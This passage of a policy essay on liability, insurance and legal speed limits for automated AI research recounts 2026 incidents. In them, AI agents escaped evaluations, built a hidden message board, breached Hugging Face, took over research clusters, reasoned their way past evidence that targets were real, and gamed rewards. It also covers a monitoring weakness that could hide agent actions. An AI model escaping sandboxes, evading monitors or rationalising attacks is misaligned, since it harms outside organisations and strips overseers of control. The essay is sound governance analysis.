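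The developer may also hold the best evidence. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, reports that after AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission that the intruder was its own AI. Hugging Face then asked for a full log of what the agents had done, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its analysis. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, notes that many legal scholars favour strict liability because AI decisions are too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect, though he thinks their reasoning is biased towards it. A rule that made developers keep logs and hand them over would help whether liability is strict or based on fault.

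Near misses are a bigger problem for Weil's proposal. Punitive damages come on top of compensation, so somebody has to be injured, sue and win. If engineers catch a model falsifying its logs and shut it down, they may learn much about the risk of losing control, but there is no victim to bring a case. A company can also settle out of court before a judge considers punitive damages. Weil acknowledges, in a discussion below his essay, that his scheme "wouldn't work very well" if developers expect few warnings of this kind.

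Weil also worries that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a company could block its agents from the one hospital network they kept damaging without fixing the fault that let them escape. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This condition is sensible, but a court would have to decide how the two risks are connected when the larger one has never materialised.

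Insurers have difficulty covering AI catastrophes because they normally set premiums from records of past losses, and there are no records of such events. They also rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, but a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of them at once. According to CSIS, OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and specialist insurers offer other companies at most $25 million to $50 million each. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies.

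Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest raising money from investors with catastrophe bonds, which already cover some hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive high interest, but they lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk. He and Weil estimate that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350–500 million, which they think could grow to $3–5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only half of the $10 billion award in the easier example above, and 0.005% of a $100 trillion harm.

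Insurance can make a company less careful. In Shavell's 1986 model, compulsory full insurance leads to the right level of care if insurers can see what precautions a company takes and adjust the premium to match. If they can't, the company takes no care, because the insurer pays for any accident and precautions bring no discount. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also finds that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on what insurers can observe. CSIS reports that insurers currently cannot check for themselves how their customers use AI. It also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that insurers largely failed to improve cybersecurity because they competed on price and enforced their requirements inconsistently.

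If insurance is compulsory and no insurer will cover a dangerous project, the project is effectively banned, and private insurers have made that decision. The state could cover the largest losses instead, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957 and as CSIS recommends for AI. Projects could then go ahead, but developers would no longer bear those losses, so the state would need to inspect their precautions, as it does at nuclear plants.

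Legislators could also make investors or business partners share the liability. Shavell suggests this for cases where they have assets and some control over the company. It would give more people a reason to ask questions. But Weil thinks sharing liability among several parties would increase the largest harm they could pay for less than tenfold. Even ten times the developer's assets would cover only a tenth of the harm in the table.

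### Holding governments to account

Damages have less effect on governments, because taxpayers pay them. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for damages only where Congress has allowed it. A minister who approves a reckless project does not lose his savings when the state loses a case. He may lose his job, but that penalty is the same whether the harm is $1 billion or $100 trillion. The project may also go wrong long after he has left office, and voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster.

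A government can be at fault for failing to regulate a company, or for developing or using dangerous AI itself, for instance in its armed forces, where secrecy makes it harder for voters and judges to find out. A state can fine a company or shut it down, but no authority has comparable power over a state. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between countries only if they have accepted its jurisdiction.

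Government accountability can operate before anyone is hurt, which tort law mostly cannot. A parliament can refuse to fund a project, and a court can order a government to follow its own laws. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, without waiting for the damage the emissions might cause. A court could similarly order a government to carry out safety inspections that an AI law required. The court would need a law or a legal right to base the order on, and a government that was still able to act.

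### When permission has to come first

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. For most everyday accidents, liability does well on all four. A shopkeeper knows which step is slippery and can usually pay for a broken leg, and the customer knows whom to sue.

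Fully automated AI research resembles this only in that the developer knows more than the authorities. The developer could pay for only a tiny part of the worst harm, and there might be nobody left to sue it. Regulation is cheap by comparison, since an inspection system that cost $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the 1% risk in the table by 0.01 percentage points. Rules are therefore needed in advance where a single mistake could cause far more harm than the developer and its insurers could pay for, where it could leave the courts unable to act, or where few smaller accidents are likely to come first.

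Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that it is generally best to combine liability with regulation, because regulators know too little about the risks and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause. A regulator could set minimum precautions for a training run, and the prospect of damages would give the developer a reason to fix problems the regulator missed. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with three other scholars who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. His view is persuasive for accidents that a company could pay for. For the largest risks, however, his proposal relies partly on compulsory insurance, which is a rule that applies before any harm occurs, with an insurer examining the company.

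A licensing law also needs penalties, but they can be imposed much earlier. A company that starts a training run without permission has broken the law on the first day, when the courts still work and nobody has been hurt. A fine of $1.5 billion might not deter a company that expected to earn $50 billion, so the authorities would also need the power to stop the run. Shavell suggests criminal liability for people who would not be careful if they had only their assets to lose. A director could go to prison for training a model without a licence, even if his company could have paid for very little of the damage from a catastrophe.

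## The 2026 incidents and pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The power to stop a dangerous training run is useful only if somebody notices the danger and the people in charge can still halt the work. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and both companies then halted part of their research. These events provide some evidence about how early AI can cause harm and whether people can interrupt a large AI project once it is running.

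### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack before deciding what safeguards they need. One evaluation, ExploitGym, has agents try to exploit weaknesses in software on isolated computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks searched for answers elsewhere, including on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

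OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were escaping. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and the store gradually became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this activity around then, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

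On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI admits in its technical report that the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents carried on until their activity broke the software store on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline the next day, repaired it and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

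OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach's blog summary of the company's timeline. It announced the attack on 16 July. It had also gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

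By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert prompted the company to begin stopping the evaluation runs. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and informed the public on 21 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible, but staff later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The company published its full reports on 26 August, 46 days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems.

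The internal team had made its observation about 46 days before the break-in, and the June alert had come 14 days before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an older tool had already given two weeks' warning, and the people who investigated its alert let the evaluation continue.

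### How long the developers did not know

Other incidents took much longer to become known. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from April. The company started to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. On 30 July, after checking 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations. In the letter, Casar's office complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

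| Incident | When it happened | Days before the developer knew | Further days before it told the public or the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | from 11 July | 9 | 1 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 44 to 74 | 10 to 40 |
| Earliest break-in (Anthropic) | April | 84 to 120 | 7 at most |

The ranges are wide because the exact dates in April and August are not public, but in all three cases the developer took longer to discover the incident than to disclose it afterwards. A legal reporting deadline, such as the 72 hours in New York's law, starts only when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one. Such a deadline could have shortened the time from discovery to disclosure by up to 37 days in the Medicare case, but it would have made almost no difference in the Hugging Face case. To shorten the time to discovery, a law would have to require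 developers to monitor their own tests or let outsiders monitor them.

There may be many more such cases. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about the matter, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

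### Harm before release

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that regulated models only after their external release would never have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part, but in a version with reduced safeguards.

When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Developers switch such safeguards off during tests to learn what a model could do without them. A model can therefore be more dangerous before its release than afterwards, and a law that required more tests without regulating how developers run them could cause more break-ins.

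Anthropic's incidents happened on another company's computers. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open, and the models had been told that there was none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have explained away the evidence that they were attacking real systems. One of them, Mythos 5, worked out that a step it was considering would be an attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that the environment was simulated.

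Anthropic audited its models before release, but later acknowledged that the audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A regulator that relied on the same audits would presumably have missed the problem too. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately faulty task with no permitted solution. These tests will help if the next incident involves similar behaviour.

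The damage in these cases was limited. At Hugging Face, the agents copied four private code repositories and a small amount of other internal data, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. The incidents are good evidence that harm can begin during development, but they show little about how bad it could get.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first ended all training and use of the model responsible, and of models derived from it, on 25 July. For two weeks it also halted some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

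On 18 August, the public learned of the two-week pause. Experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune (2026). Even the lower estimate is four times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53. OpenAI also expected its new controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training.

A second reason to slow down, unrelated to Hugging Face, emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. The company's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

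OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level and judged that the new safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. So a threshold OpenAI had written in advance did slow its work, but OpenAI also decided whether the model had crossed it and when the danger was under control, reaching both conclusions within 25 days.

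The same post gives some evidence that the extra work helped. OpenAI built a simulated version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had designed the test around an incident it already understood, and was evaluating its own model.

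The improvement did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a wider halt began at OpenAI because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

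OpenAI used the September pause to attack its own defences with teams of agents. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not tell the public that work had restarted until 23 October, 22 days later.

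### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic had interrupted its work twice before the summer. In February it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks its models train on, for about a month. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

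The April freeze is especially relevant to automated research because human checkers had fallen behind. Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and new faults appeared faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June. Anthropic could catch up only by stopping new work.

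After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, though some environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

The two companies disagreed in August about how much to pause. Anthropic said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI announced its two-week halt. Both companies were expected to go public, so each had a financial reason not to fall behind. Each applied its own standard for when to pause because there was no outside standard.

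Anthropic announced its longest delay on 30 November, after it had sold its shares. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks later. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* attributes the delay to a higher safety standard rather than any incident. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which Mathur and KTVU do not mention.

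*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay. That is encouraging, but shareholders' first reaction to a six-week delay is weak evidence of how they would react to a six-month one.

### Who could have ordered a stop

No government ordered any of these pauses. Official inquiries mostly came later and examined what had already happened. In September, US Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. That inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. A hearing in Sydney followed. By 1 October, OpenAI had ended both of its training halts.

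The pauses are still evidence against Vinge's view that competition would keep the work going. In 2026, with no law binding everyone, two leading developers halted valuable work while their rivals carried on. But the halts were short and mostly partial, and the companies always meant to resume. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He favours slowing down and proposes legislation to do it.

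The companies could stop because they still controlled the chips their models needed to run. Their staff could end an evaluation, lock away a model or leave a training run switched off. Even so, after identifying its agents as the attackers, OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down the last known version of the responsible model family. It would presumably have taken much longer if copies had been running on other people's computers.

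Stopping also depends on seeing what the agents are doing. In October the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

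Under a stricter rule for the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but by OpenAI's own description people still have to carry it out, and fully automatic shutdown for severe problems is a future goal. In June the staff on call let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a good enough reason under the new rule.

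A group of agents can do a lot in half an hour, even though that is a short time for a person. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions. If the agents spread these evenly over the five days from 9 to 13 July, they took about 70 every half hour. Faster agents could take far more actions before anyone had finished reading the alert.

Voluntary pauses would also set companies back further as research accelerated. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a company that stopped for six weeks would miss about 14 months of progress at today's pace. A rival with similar technology that kept working could gain that much ground, so companies would have the strongest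 reason to continue at the time when a pause might matter most.

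## Proposals for a speed limit on automated AI research

A law that slowed all AI companies equally would let each one slow down without falling behind its rivals, as it would if it paused alone. In 2026, researchers, employees and executives of AI companies proposed several limits of this kind. Most would apply to the research itself, so they would cover even models that no customer ever used.

### Moving the rules into the laboratory

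In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for the ability to slow AI development. They feared that automated research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results. The letter had 1,224 signatures and endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

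An earlier paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* by Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), set out what developers should do once AI agents were significantly accelerating their work. For instance, staff should still understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power. The first requirement is an indirect speed limit on research, because the company has to wait for people to understand each model before moving on to the next.

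GovAI's September paper directly proposes a speed limit. It warns that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. The word "may" allows for a gap between the start of an explosion and the point of no return. Nobody knows how long that gap would last, so the paper mostly recommends steps for governments to take before an explosion begins.

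Some proposals would have developers report to governments how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research budgets, and whether and how they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions. AI's role in these decisions could be more informative than the share of work it does. A company whose AI writes 95% of the code while people choose every experiment is easier to redirect than one whose AI writes 60% of the code and also decides what to train next.

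Other recommendations would restrain the process through safety requirements for continued development and a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. The rest would prepare society for the effects, with emergency plans for AI-driven cyberattacks, mass unemployment or a loss of control. Such plans would be useful even if the speed limit failed. GovAI's summary of the paper doesn't give a figure for the speed limit, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested one two months later.

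### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's position became stricter during 2026. In June he wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he wanted to slow AI progress itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

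He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. Current models show many of the relevant faults, so researchers could now use the time a slowdown would give them. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The first step in his plan was "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Some bank supervisors work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI followed.

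In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that is right, AI accounted for almost half of the company's progress. To know whether an intelligence explosion was starting, a government would need figures like this from every frontier developer. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

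On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and again before using it internally, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could block those it judged too dangerous. Pacing would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they advanced their models further (Common Dreams, 2026).

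UA.News describes the regulator as having the power to ban a model's release. If the regulator could block only release, a company could still use the banned model internally to build a better one.

The speed limit deals with internal use more directly. Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks current AI cannot do this but may be able to soon. Under his proposal, Congress would forbid developers from using a new frontier model for research on more capable models during the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's hostile article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exemption for safety research.

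These rules would have slowed the imaginary Californian developer that finished a model on 1 January 2028 and used it for four months to build the next one. The company would have had to assess the risks before the training run and again before its engineers started using the model. With a 90-day wait, it could not have used the model to build a successor until 31 March. If the work still took four months, the successor would have been ready at the end of July instead of the end of April, and the company would have built one new model by the end of the year instead of two.

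In that example, staff discovered on 10 February that the model was falsifying logs. A 90-day wait would still have been in force then, so they could have found the problem before the model did any work on its successor, provided that their tests revealed it. A 14-day wait would have ended almost four weeks before the discovery.

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that states should mostly remain free to go further than the law does, and that a company should still be liable for harm even if it has complied with AI legislation. He would keep liability based on fault, whereas Weil would make developers pay however careful they had been.

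### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models become. In June it called for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, 2026). On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested how developers might measure a limit.

His measure is perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a language model is, on average, about the next token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8. If these are natural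 logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.2. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

Developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they met milestones, defined in advance, for understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman backed the idea. A few hours after Amodei published his outline, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become.

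A ceiling like this could restrain an intelligence explosion more than a waiting period could. Automated research might bring a developer to the ceiling sooner, but the developer would then have to stop until monitoring improved, whereas it could always continue after a 90-day waiting period. However, Pachocki proposed an industry standard, which would bind only the companies that accepted it unless legislators made it compulsory.

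Perplexity would also miss much of the progress. It measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's score, they could have made most of the same advances.

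Scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Nobody knows where the ceiling should be either, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The measure still has an advantage over counting the computation in a training run. As a METR employee pointed out in a personal capacity, counting computation misses the gains from more efficient methods.

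OpenAI has also moved some of its own checks earlier. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Altman said in September that the company now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that an activity is safe enough, before certain reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. A law could require an outside body to approve the safety case before the run begins.

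### What a 90-day wait would do

The effect of a waiting period depends on what the developer can do during it. In the growth model used earlier, the first doubling of software takes six months, each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after 30 months. Assume also that each doubling requires one new model.

If staff can prepare everything else during the wait, the wait only sets a minimum time between models. A 90-day wait then has the same effect as the three-month minimum training time considered earlier, so every doubling from the fifth onwards takes three months. At four doublings a year, software improves 16-fold (2^4) annually.

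If nobody can start on the successor until the wait is over, every generation takes 90 days longer. The first doubling takes nine months instead of six. Growth still accelerates, but it never quite reaches 16-fold a year, because each doubling would take three months even if the research were instant.

| Length of wait | First doubling slowed, if the wait only sets a minimum | Upper limit on growth in a year | Software after three years, if the wait only sets a minimum | Software after three years, if the wait delays all work |
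|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | no limit | infinite by month 30 | infinite by month 30 |
| 14 days | 13th | about 67 million times | about 540 million times | about 33,000 times |
| 60 days | 6th | about 64 times | about 4,000 times | 64 times |
| 90 days | 5th | about 16 times | about 1,000 times | 32 times |

A 14-day wait would hardly restrain growth. Training times or a shortage of chips would limit it first, so the huge numbers for 14 days are not realistic forecasts. A 90-day wait would keep the formula from reaching infinity, but software would still improve much faster than at the beginning, when it doubled every six months, or quadrupled each year.

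The main benefit of a speed limit is that people would have the same amount of time to study each model. Without a limit, the twentieth doubling would take less than three days, which is too short for any safety team to examine a model properly. A 90-day wait would give safety teams as much time with the twentieth model as with the fifth.

Three months may still be too short, since Anthropic took roughly three to four months to discover its earliest known break-in. A longer wait helps only if somebody is looking for such problems.

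In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would come between the takeoff of recursive self-improvement and an extremely advanced AI. A 14-day wait before each one would add at most 84 days. A 60-day wait would add up to about a year and a 90-day wait up to a year and a half, which is roughly the extra time that Amodei said researchers needed. Anthropic's own rule would therefore add far less time than its chief executive wants, but the proposed law might add enough if every day of waiting delayed the next model.

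### How developers could get round it

A developer could keep working during the 90-day wait by using its older models. In the growth model, the previous AI model supplies half as much research labour as the new one, so in 90 days it could do the work the new one would do in 45. The wait would therefore set the developer back by only 45 days.

Once research was very fast, an older model could finish several generations before the wait was over. Each doubling in the series takes 80% as long as the one before, with twice as much labour, so it needs 1.6 times as much work. An older model that needed 20 days for one doubling would therefore need 32 for the next. It would complete both in 52 days, within a 90-day wait, so growth could exceed the limit of 16-fold a year. To prevent this, legislators would also have to set a minimum interval between new frontier models, regardless of which models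 helped build them.

Even then, a developer that saved up its discoveries and put two doublings into every model could improve its software 256-fold a year while still waiting 90 days between models. Two companies could also obey the law and produce the same result by finishing their models 45 days apart and copying each other's methods, so that the best model in the world doubled in efficiency eight times a year. To prevent this, the wait would have to restart for everyone whenever anyone advanced the frontier, which would be difficult to enforce and would let one company hold up all the others.

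*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also mentions limiting how much capabilities may increase in a month and requiring pauses at certain levels of capability. A monthly limit would cover large jumps as well as frequent ones, but inspectors would have to measure capability reliably. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the idea of pacing to a pause.

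A waiting period needs less measurement, since an inspector mainly has to know when training ended and what the model has done since. But developers continually adjust their models and could describe each improvement as an update to an old model. They could also describe capabilities research as safety research. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways, but also makes it a better researcher.

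Anthropic currently draws this line itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check whether the company keeps to its 14 days. Embedded evaluators might be able to, especially if the company gave them records of which model used which chips and for what purpose. They would need software to help, because agents could run far more experiments in 90 days than a few people could read about.

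The law would also assume that a developer can keep its new model from doing AI research. US Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei in September whether he would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, "now and in the future", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). A model that got round its restrictions could start work on its successor in the first week, and a waiting period would help only if people could still stop it.

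### Those who want a stricter law

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal regulations are in place. Sanders compared Amodei's plan to easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff. Slowing down can be sensible if developers use the time to find out where the danger lies, but it doesn't help if they intend to continue whatever they find. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. But the company would be judging its own safety, so only the mandatory thresholds and the power to block models could force it to stop.

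Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, said the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The growth model supports him, since yearly software growth still rises from fourfold to almost sixteenfold even with a 90-day wait.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to deciding about models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict what a model could do. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. This fear has some basis, since Anthropic's audits before release missed serious misalignment in 2026. The objection is stronger against the testing rules than against the wait, which applies to every new frontier model whether or not anyone has found a fault in it.

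Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would support them. He said its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to show that the danger was close before acting, which is much harder than showing that 90 days have not passed. Amodei has promised to make advocacy for his principles one of his top priorities, so Congress could test Bullock's prediction by writing the proposals into a bill.

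### Those who think it is too early or too costly

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, accept that AI may soon automate its own research but are less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain pacing would do more good than harm, particularly if governments regulated badly. They would first define thresholds at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

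They also want any policy to do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. A minimum interval between models would meet this condition. If software took six months to double and each later doubling took longer, a 90-day minimum would never delay anything. Amodei's version would do more harm, because a developer would lose three months of its new model's help with every generation even if progress was slowing down. Legislators could limit the harm by applying the wait only once a developer's models were improving faster than an agreed rate, but they would then depend on measurements that do not yet exist.

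The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) because officials lack the metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control that it needs, as well as enough certified assessors. Producing both will take years. The institute warns that Congress might override state laws before the metrics and assessors are ready, leaving a period with neither state nor federal protection. A fixed waiting period could take effect sooner, since it relies more on dates than on new metrics.

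The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei's plan would give officials a kill switch over AI without ensuring that they behaved well, Freedom Bunker reports. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. An agency that could extend the wait indefinitely would have great power over a company, so the law should set a maximum or let a court review each extension. The complaint about competitors is less convincing when applied to the wait itself, which would slow the companies at the frontier and give others time to catch up, although expensive audits could have the opposite effect.

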